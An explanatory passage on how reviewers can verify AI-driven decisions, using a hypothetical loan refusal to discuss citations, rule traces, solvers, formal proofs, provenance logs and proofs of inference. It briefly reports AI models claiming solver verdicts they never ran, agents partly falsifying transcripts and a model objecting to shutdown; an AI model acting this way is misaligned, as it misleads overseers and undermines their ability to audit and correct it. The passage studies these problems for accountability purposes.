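Research agents also overstate what they find. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the evidence that partly supports it. Ordinary support checks can miss this because a cited page may contain a sentence that agrees with the conclusion. The researchers therefore had one program search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for exceptions and contrary findings. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5.

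For all seven systems, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, a level the researchers treat as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was between 85% and 93%, depending on the question set. The exact shares are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of these verdicts.

One cause is that the agents had read very little. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search excerpts for the rest, typically about 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. An excerpt of that length could include a lending policy's rule on missed payments but omit the exception for illness in the next paragraph. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either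 step alone helped much less.

### Real law from the wrong date

Suppose the bank replaced its March lending policy in April with one that raised the limit on repayments from 40% to 50% of income. If Nora applied in May, the sentence about the 40% limit would still match the March version that the system fetched. Recall and precision would not change, but the bank would have refused her under a rule that no longer applied.

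de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, describes the same failure in legal research. Brazil's constitution has listed social rights since 1988, but housing joined the list only in 2000. If someone asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999, a system may fetch the current text, answer yes and cite a genuine article of the constitution. Retrieval systems usually choose passages by how similar they are to the question. The old and new versions of the article share most of their words, so similarity gives no good reason to prefer the right one.

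The effect of a legal provision can also change while its wording stays the same. Brazil's constitutional presumption of innocence has had the same text since 1988. In 1991 the courts held that it allowed a sentence to begin after a failed first appeal. They reversed this in 2009, returned to it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. Someone who opens the cited article can confirm that the quotation is accurate but won't learn about these changes.

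An excerpt may also omit the words that give a provision its legal effect. One line of the Brazilian constitution names religious bodies and their charities, but the prohibition on taxing them appears earlier in the same article. A system that stores the line separately may cite it for the prohibition, which the line does not contain.

De Martim wants legal databases to store each version of a provision with the dates on which it applied and the official act that created or ended it. A fixed procedure, rather than the language model, would then select the version for the relevant date, though the model could still interpret the question and write the answer. De Martim supports the proposal with legal theory and examples, but does not measure how often existing systems fail. The proposal suggests a simple test, in which a reviewer asks the system for a provision as it stood on a past date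 and compares the result with the official record. Such a database would not settle what an ambiguous provision means or whether a provision applies to disputed facts.

### Did the model use the source?

Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. These post-hoc citations may be accurate, but they can't show where the answer came from. Other systems fetch documents before they write and add citations as they go. Even then, the model may answer from what it learned in training and cite a document that happens to agree.

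Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and cite a document that confirms it. The result looks the same as if the model had used the document.

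Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from real users with five Wikipedia passages each, and picked out short phrases in its answers that it had given citations for, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase to a document other than the one cited for it and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

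The experiment by Wallat and colleagues shows that Command R+ often chose citations by shallow matching. Their summary that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful goes too far, because they measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They also tested only one model, and they acknowledge that adding the phrase may have changed how it reached its answer.

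*CiteChoice* (2026), a related audit of AI search, examined pairs of documents that support the same fact. It reports that how a document presents its material affects which of the two the system cites. Either citation would be correct, so a reader who checks only for support would see nothing wrong.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured reliance more directly. They took a fact from a model's answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false date has used the passages, and a model that repeats the original date has answered from memory. They calculated

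memory rate = answers that keep the original fact ÷ answers that clearly use either the original or the false one

Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory in 70 of 446 cases, or 15.7%. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Larger models store more facts, so they can answer more questions from memory. In the four largest models tested, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, similar to the share for answers drawn from the passages.

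The rates depend on how much the researchers change the fact. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, presumably because the latter dates were harder to believe. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and objected that the source seemed wrong. A reviewer would arguably want this response, and the researchers did not count it as answering from memory.

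Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to models picking citations that agree with what they have written. That explains ordinary use well, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it fits their experiment less well, because they had removed the original date from the passages. In the 35 answers from memory they examined for one model, the cited passage never contained the date in the answer. A careful reader would have noticed this, so part of the failure lies in the program.

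Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods, and the best one measured the probability the model assigned to the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was too inaccurate for flagging citations in practice. They conclude that the method detects what the model had already learned, and that a model can have learned a fact and still take it from the passage.

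*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that only the network's internals can show whether a citation is faithful. That seems too strict, since replacing a fact and rerunning the model also tests cause and effect. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a simpler version of this test, which removes one document at a time and records whether the answer or its citations change. But this version can miss a source that the model used, because the answer may stay the same if another document contains the same information.

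Nora's bank could run either test without access to the model's weights. It could change the limit in the lending policy from 40% to 60% and see whether the model still refuses her. If so, the model may have applied a typical limit learned in training, or refused her for another reason. The model is unlikely to have memorised anything about Nora, so her income and missed payments almost certainly came from her file. Finding which training documents a typical limit came from is a separate provenance problem.

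### What a layperson can check

Citations are arguably the form of justification that a layperson can best check. Quanta could look for the two cited judgments without a computer scientist, and the department's failure to produce them gave the company a ground for its challenge. Contestability contrasts this with an order based on an unexplained risk score, which an importer cannot look up. To challenge that order, the importer would need the department to have kept the data behind the score, and would need someone with authority to recalculate it.

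The claim is strongest for facts about the person who received the decision. Nora knows her income and why she missed two payments, so she may spot an error in the credit report that an auditor would miss. If she has the relevant page, she can also see that the policy makes an exception for illness.

Citations are a weaker justification for answers about law and medicine. Wallat and colleagues note that complex documents can make it difficult to check even whether a source supports an answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* adds that the people who depend most on AI for information may lack the expertise to judge its sources. Most people could discover that a case in Gadiya's penalty order did not exist, but someone had to read and understand the judgment to see that a real case did not establish the stated rule. Checking whether a law was in force requires a reliable history of its amendments, and checking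 a smoothed conclusion requires reading the other cited documents too.

Citations are also harder to check when there are many of them. Nora can open five in an evening, but a research report may have more than a hundred. Its author can make checking easier by quoting the exact passage and giving its page and the edition or date. With those details, Nora would have found the sentence about illness almost at once, without searching the whole lending policy.

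Even perfect citations would not show why the bank refused her. The letter could cite her debts and the lending policy accurately and still omit a factor that changed the decision. In the loan case from Arcuschin and colleagues, the mention of religion was such a factor.

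## When does a rule trace or a formal proof settle the matter?

If a program refuses Nora a loan by applying explicit rules, her bank can show her which rules the program applied. That removes any doubt about whether the lending policy played a part. These traces are much older than language models, and researchers had found their main weakness by the early 1980s.

### What a rule trace records

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could reach the goal, treated the unknown conditions in those rules as new goals, and asked the doctor for facts such as laboratory results.

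*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN has already recorded that an organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye) and able to grow with or without oxygen. The program then prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, it displays Rule 037: if an organism with these properties did not come from a hospital, there is strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1, that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

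Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain, to Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain and shows that the program's finding about oxygen came from Rule 027. For the gram stain, the display reads "You said so", followed by the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These answers come from a record of every goal, the rules the program tried, and whether each rule succeeded. If a rule failed, the record includes the condition that wasn't met. With a similar record from her bank, Nora could ask how the program established that her repayments were too high, and trace the reasoning back to the income figure it used. If that figure was her weekly pay, she would have found the mistake.

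*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares generating explanations from a program's code and execution log with writing them in advance. Prewritten text can become false when someone changes the program but forgets to update the text. Generated explanations do not have this problem, and they are faithful for much the same reason as the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

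A rule trace may still be hard to read. Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, the trace showed the program adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. It contained no plain statement that the program was lowering the dose.

### Why the rule is right

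More seriously, Swartout objected that a trace describes what a program did but not why that was reasonable. In 1979, medical students and junior doctors tried the digitalis program and asked questions aloud as they worked. When one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The programmer had needed this knowledge to write the rule, but the program could run without it, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

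Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (first published in 1983) describes the same problem in a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. The rule mentioned neither effect, so MYCIN could show a student only that it had applied the rule.

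Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried rules in the order people had entered them, which often determined the question it asked first. In rules about the causes of disease, its certainty figures combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment, so a reviewer could easily have misread 0.8 as a probability.

Someone who knows the reason for a rule can recognise an exception. A doctor might accept stained teeth if a child had a dangerous infection that no other drug could treat. Nora's bank presumably counts missed payments because they often predict further ones. That is a weaker reason for refusing someone who missed two payments during an illness that is now over. The trace would show that the rule applied to Nora but would not help anyone decide whether it should have.

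Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the digitalis program itself. Its inputs included medical facts, such as the effect of high calcium on the heart, and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something makes it more dangerous. XPLAIN recorded how it derived each step from these, so a doctor could ask for the reason behind a step. Those reasons still rest on facts and principles that people supplied, and a reviewer has to decide whether to accept them. Experts may not be able to justify them either, since Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

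### Robodebt

A program can follow its rules perfectly and still produce an unlawful decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this on a large scale, using simple arithmetic. According to Services Australia, the country's welfare agency, the scheme ran from early 2015 until late 2019 and looked for overpaid recipients by comparing the income they had reported with tax office data. If a difference remained unexplained, the agency could estimate their income by averaging.

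According to the official inquiry, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the system divided the income evenly among the fortnights in a period, often the employment period the employer had given, unless the recipient supplied details that explained the difference.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights with no income. The employer has given the whole year as the period of employment. The system calculates

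A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

The claimant truthfully reported no income for each fortnight on benefits, but the system now assigns A$1,000 to each of them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, even though the claimant owes nothing.

A trace of this calculation would be faithful, and the claimant could check every line with a calculator, but the rule itself is wrong. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt royal commission findings* quotes the explanation that an annual figure cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials had averaged incomes relatively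 rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting the result would be reliable. A trace from either period would show the same "divide by 26" step.

Robodebt wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. No rule trace could have revealed the dishonesty or collusion. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) went through thousands of documents and heard from more than 40 witnesses when it investigated six people Holmes had referred to it.

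Explicit rules make this kind of fault easier to find. A welfare lawyer who saw the division by 26 could object to it at once, but a neural network that had learned the same shortcut would contain no such line. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford warned about the problem in 2017, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* recounts, but the scheme continued for another two years.

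### Translating a case into logic

Lending policies and application files are mostly in ordinary language, which a rule-based program cannot use directly. Some newer systems have a language model translate the rules and the facts into logic, and then run a solver to work out what follows. Many use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. To test whether a refusal follows, the solver adds the opposite of the refusal and looks for a contradiction:

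the refusal follows if the rules, the facts and "not refused" cannot all be true

Suppose the policy is "We decline applicants who missed two payments in a year, unless illness was the cause." If the language model translates the whole sentence and records Nora's illness, the solver finds that a refusal does not follow. If it leaves out the exception, the solver proves that the bank must refuse her. The solver's logic is correct in both cases, so a reviewer who checked only its steps would accept both results.

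*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists other ways a translation can go wrong. The model may drop a "not", confuse "all" with "some", invent a premise or reverse an if-then rule. A reversed rule is easy to overlook. "If the bank refuses someone, that person has missed payments" does not mean the bank refuses everyone who has missed payments.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, measured how much depends on the translation. They used 100 invented tax cases and nine sections of the US tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. Models translated these into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced these results:

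| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax without a solver | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the rules and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Experts translate the rules, GPT-5 translates the case | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| As above, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 |

When GPT-5 translated everything, about 20% of the answers it did produce were wrong. With rules that experts had translated, this fell to about 9%. The experts' rules don't account for all of the improvement, because GPT-5 was then also given five similar cases that people had already translated. Newer models would probably do better, but real tax law is harder than the edited version. Jurayj and colleagues value the method partly because an auditor can inspect the program afterwards and be certain that it produced the answer.

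Contracts proved harder in *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026). Five models translated clauses from real confidentiality agreements, along with a statement about each clause, into programs. A solver then determined whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The verdict was wrong in 25.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and more than half for the other three models. Some translations still did not work as programs after three attempts at repair, and others included legal obligations that were not in the clause.

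Legal language is part of the difficulty. One clause allowed a company to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that the company could use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly, this follows only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed. When the researchers relabelled an existing set of examples by strict logic, 71 statements that had counted as implied no longer did. The two labellers agreed on only 81% of cases, so some of the models' errors may be open to dispute.

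Wang and colleagues also told the models to run the solver and report its verdict. All five sometimes reported a verdict without running the solver, and that verdict differed from the solver's real result. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though the second figure falls to 28.6% when programs that failed to work are excluded. All five models' reported verdicts were right more often than the solver's, but that doesn't help a reviewer who relies on the claim that a solver produced the verdict. An auditor of Nora's bank should ask for the solver's log rather than the model's description of it.

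Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product of this kind, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) announced its extension to Australia. A language model first translates the policy into logic, and the company's experts can correct the result before anyone uses it. Several language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into logic. By default, the system approves an answer only if the translations agree and the solver proves that the answer follows from the policy.

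*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system and gives an example. A pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this is not enough. At the ordinary pensioner's rate, admission costs $35.75 with tax. But the park also sells credit at a discount, and buying 15 credits reduces the total to $35.34, even though using credit lowers the pensioner's discount. The solver returned both possibilities, which shows that the chatbot's "no" does not follow from the policy. Two Claude models had accepted the "no" with plausible but faulty reasoning. A reviewer can confirm the solver's result by adding up the two bills.

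The developers aim for at least 99% on a measure they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals ÷ all decisions

In a test on questions about written policies, the strictest setting of a solver-based system scored 99.4%, with 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. The score counts only wrong approvals as errors, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. Of this system's 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. When three language models judged the answers without a solver and had to agree, they approved more than twice as many valid answers, and 7.6% of their approvals were wrong. On this test, the solver made approvals only slightly more reliable.

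AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy". If accuracy means the share of all verdicts that are right, the system's accuracy in this test was 42.4%, because it withheld approval from so many valid answers. The advertised figure may refer to soundness or to another test. Withholding approval can be sensible for a bank if a person then reviews the answer, but the bank should know how often this will happen.

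An approval also covers only what the translated policy can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

To catch translation errors automatically, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then have a solver compare the two logical versions (*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*). A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because both versions may lack the same exception. If the first translation drops the words about illness, the English version will probably lack them too, and the second translation will match the first. Nora would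 notice the omission if she saw the English version beside the policy.

To make better use of the lawyer's time, Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and that a lawyer decide whether to accept them. In Nora's case, the set might contain only the assumption that a missed payment counts even if illness caused it. The bank would then have to defend that assumption openly.

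### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof in mathematics is the clearest case of a justification that a reviewer can check without knowing how anyone found it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a random search produced the steps.

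On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, a fluid described by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Because a computer has checked the proof, nobody needs to read what the agents wrote while working on it to confirm that it is valid.

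How they found it matters for other reasons. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof checker can't settle this dispute, because the proof would pass no matter who had the idea.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, the claim that |x| = x, where |x| is the size of x without its sign, holds for 3 but not for −3. If someone declares x to be non-negative, the checker will accept a proof, although the claim is false for numbers in general.

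Similar mistakes have affected tests of AI systems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a set of competition problems in Lean and found statements that left out part of the original problem, added helpful assumptions or covered only non-negative numbers. A model that proved one of these easier statements still received full credit. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) states that software can check a proof with complete certainty, but no automated system can confirm with high certainty that a formal statement matches the informal one. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a method that accepted a smaller share of wrong translations than the alternatives in its tests on 1,810 pairs of statements, but a person still needs to read an important theorem.

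For the Navier–Stokes proof, that person would check that the formal equations are the right ones, that "smooth" and "blow up" have their usual meanings, and that the statement allows an outside force, which the official prize problem permits. Someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one would need a different theorem, which Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in November with a lot of help from AI. The reviewer should also check that the proof assumes no extra axioms and has no gaps marked for later, both of which software can list. These checks take expertise, but much less work than following the proof.

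### Proof and understanding

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argued in September 2026 that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

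The objection concerns what people can do with the proof, not whether the theorem is true. A mathematician who understands why a flow blows up may be able to apply the idea to other equations or recognise where it will fail. Human referees often learn a proof's ideas while checking it. A computer can now check a proof without anyone learning those ideas, so mathematicians have to seek that understanding separately. Developers can train models to write solutions that weaker checkers can follow, but the main idea may still be hard to find even when each step is easy.

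Clancey similarly complained that MYCIN's rules could be correct but came without their reasons. Whether a reviewer needs the reasons depends on what they have to decide. Someone who needs to know only whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is true can rely on the checked proof. An official reviewing Nora's refusal also has to judge whether the bank should apply its rule to someone who was ill, which requires knowing the rule's purpose.

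## What do provenance records let a reviewer establish?

An official who reviews Nora's refusal needs to know more than the purpose of the bank's rule. A good provenance record also shows which credit report the system used, which version of the model ran and who approved the result. Cobbe and colleagues want reviewers to look at the whole process, not only the model, and call for records at four stages. The last column of this table gives invented examples of what a reviewer could learn from each record about Nora's refusal.

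| Stage | What the organisation records | What a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The problem it wants to solve, its assessment of the risks, and the terms on which it bought the system | The bank bought the system for credit cards and later used it for car loans. |
| Model building | Where the data came from, how engineers prepared them, and how they trained and tested the model | Nobody tested the system on applicants who had been ill. |
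| Decision-making | The inputs and output in each case, the versions in use, what staff did, and what happened afterwards | An employee confirmed the refusal after forty seconds. |
| Investigation | Who examined the system, what they found, and what changed as a result | An auditor had already criticised the short confirmation times. |

No single organisation holds all of this. The supplier knows how it trained the model, while the bank knows why it bought the system and what its employee did.

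### The refusal as a record

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, offers a common way to write provenance records. *PROV-DM*, its main specification, uses three basic elements: entities, such as documents, models and decisions; activities, which use entities and produce new ones; and agents, which bear responsibility for both. According to Dublin Core, W3C published the twelve PROV documents on 30 April 2013, and people use the standard for purposes including audit trails and regulatory compliance.

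Nora's record has two activities, the assessment by the loan system and the confirmation by the employee. Software such as the prov library can produce statements like these:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(assessment, application-form)` | The assessment used Nora's form. |
| `used(assessment, credit-report)` | It used the three-week-old credit report. |
| `used(assessment, policy-march)` | It used the March edition of the lending policy. |
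| `used(assessment, model-4.2)` | It used version 4.2 of the model. |
| `wasAssociatedWith(assessment, loan-system)` | The bank's loan system carried it out. |
| `wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, assessment)` | The assessment produced the recommendation to decline. |
| `used(confirmation, recommendation)` | The confirmation used that recommendation. |
| `wasAssociatedWith(confirmation, employee-27)` | Employee 27 carried out the confirmation. |
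| `actedOnBehalfOf(employee-27, bank)` | The employee acted for the bank. |
| `wasGeneratedBy(refusal, confirmation)` | The confirmation produced the refusal. |

A reviewer can use these statements to trace the refusal back to the employee, the recommendation, the model and the documents. If the bank had replaced its lending policy before Nora applied, the reviewer would see that the system had used the old one. Each activity can also have a start and an end time, which is where the forty seconds come from.

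No statement links the confirmation to Nora's form. If the bank's software logs every file that employees open, the employee approved the refusal without looking at the form. If the software logs only some files, the employee may have looked at it without leaving a record.

The record does not show why these inputs led to a refusal. Under W3C's rules, the fact that the assessment used the form and produced the recommendation does not imply that the recommendation derives from the form. Whoever writes the record has to assert that separately, and if the system is a neural network, they may not know whether it is true. Even a correct assertion would cover the whole form, including lines that made no difference to the recommendation.

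The bank writes this record itself, but it can make later changes detectable by giving an outsider a hash of the record on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to work from transcripts that AI agents had partly falsified. A hash stored out of the agents' reach would have exposed any later edits, though not a transcript that was false from the start.

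A provenance record needs to identify the exact version of the model, because performance can change between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. If a record named the model only as "GPT-4", a reviewer couldn't tell from that name which of the two versions produced the output.

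Systems that act on their own need longer records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a "decision–action lineage", which runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effects. This record has an entry for every point where one AI agent hands work to another.

### Running the decision again

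If the records include the inputs, the instructions and the model version, a reviewer could ask the supplier to run Nora's application again. If the answer is the same, the reviewer can change one detail, such as the missed payments, and see whether the answer changes. A new answer could come from that change, but the same model also often gives different answers to the same input.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because most systems pick each token partly at random. A supplier can avoid it by always taking the token with the highest score, or by recording the seed, a number that determines the random choices. Differences remain even then, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then

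(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first sum, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time it adds a 4. The order of addition therefore affects the result.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of the problem to the way servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. If the model's scores for "approve" and "decline" were nearly equal, Nora's result could depend on how many other people were using the service that Monday morning.

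The team turned off random choice and asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The team then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

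Others have since reduced the slowdown. The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their repeatable mode in September 2025. *LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, repeats the calculation in a fixed order and discards any tokens that don't match. Only requests that need repeatability require the extra computation, so a bank could use the method for loan decisions and leave its customer chatbot at full speed.

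A model that repeats its decision on one machine may decide differently on another. Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model with random sampling turned off, varying the type and number of GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and how many prompts were processed together. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Nora's record should therefore include the hardware and the software version. The supplier also has to keep the old model so that the decision can be rerun. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a reviewer would still need Anthropic to run them.

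A rerun can be useful evidence without matching the original output exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) reruns a provider's output with the same seed and tolerates small disagreements. In its tests, an honest rerun reproduced more than 98% of tokens, and 300 tokens were enough to show that a provider had secretly used a more compressed version of the model. A one-word refusal is too short for this test, but a reviewer can run Nora's application many times instead. If 55 of 100 runs end in "decline", the bank's decision was close to random.

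### Proving which model ran

In a rerun, the reviewer has to trust the supplier to use the same model as before. A supplier could save money by using a small model for everyday decisions and the advertised one for audits. Cryptographic proofs of inference are designed to prevent this. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After a decision, it produces a proof that

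output = committed model applied to the recorded input

Anyone with the input and the output can check the proof without seeing the weights. A supplier that used different weights would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

Proofs take far longer to produce than the answers they cover. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes on one GPU to prove a run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,048 tokens of text. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, a proof costs about 50 cents. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much older model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters.

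A bank could afford 50 cents per loan decision. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model, with 12 billion parameters, was about the size of the one Sun and colleagues handled. Neither paper covers a model as large as the leading commercial ones. These methods also require a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. The bank would have to use that version for its real decisions, because otherwise the proof would apply to a slightly different model.

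A cheaper option is to use a processor that signs a statement identifying the software it ran, but the reviewer must then trust the processor. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret signing keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a dishonest supplier would have.

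Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed model turned the recorded input into "decline". It would not resolve most of Nora's complaint, because the input might contain the wrong income and the model might be biased. A proof is more useful for connecting her case to an audit. If an auditor had found that the model with this commitment discriminated against people who had been ill, the bank could not claim that a different model had refused her.

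### Tracing an answer to its training data

All these records begin with a finished model. But the model may have refused Nora because of a typical repayment limit it learned in training, and a reviewer may want to know where that limit came from.

One tool, *OLMoTrace*, searches a model's training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2025) built it at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. For the institute's OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. The tool needs access to the training data, which the institute publishes, so Nora's bank could not use it on a model whose maker keeps the data secret.

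A match does not show that the document caused the answer. Suppose the model wrote "repayments should not exceed 40% of income", and the tool found that sentence on a personal finance website. The model might have written it even without that page, since many others give the same advice in different words. Those other pages may have influenced the model more, but a search for matching text would miss them. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

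Influence estimates are meant to measure causes. They use

influence ≈ change in the answer's log-probability ÷ small increase in the document's weight in training

A positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. Researchers can't retrain a large model for every document, so they approximate the effect from the finished model.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic estimated which training texts most influenced a model's output, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test examined a reply in which the model objected to being shut down. The most influential texts for a small model mostly shared words with the exchange, while those for the largest model were more often related by theme, such as stories about machines that want to survive. A search for matching text would probably have missed these stories.

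Chang and colleagues (2024) compared influence estimates with keyword search, using a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a given fact. But when the researchers trained the model a little more on the documents each method had found, those from the influence method raised the probability of the correct answer more. A document can therefore support an answer without having done much to produce it.

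Influence estimates are approximate, and the influence on a single answer is often spread over many documents. A reviewer looking for the origin of a 40% limit would probably find a large body of similar advice rather than one source.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act will make some organisations keep logs. Article 12 requires any system that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

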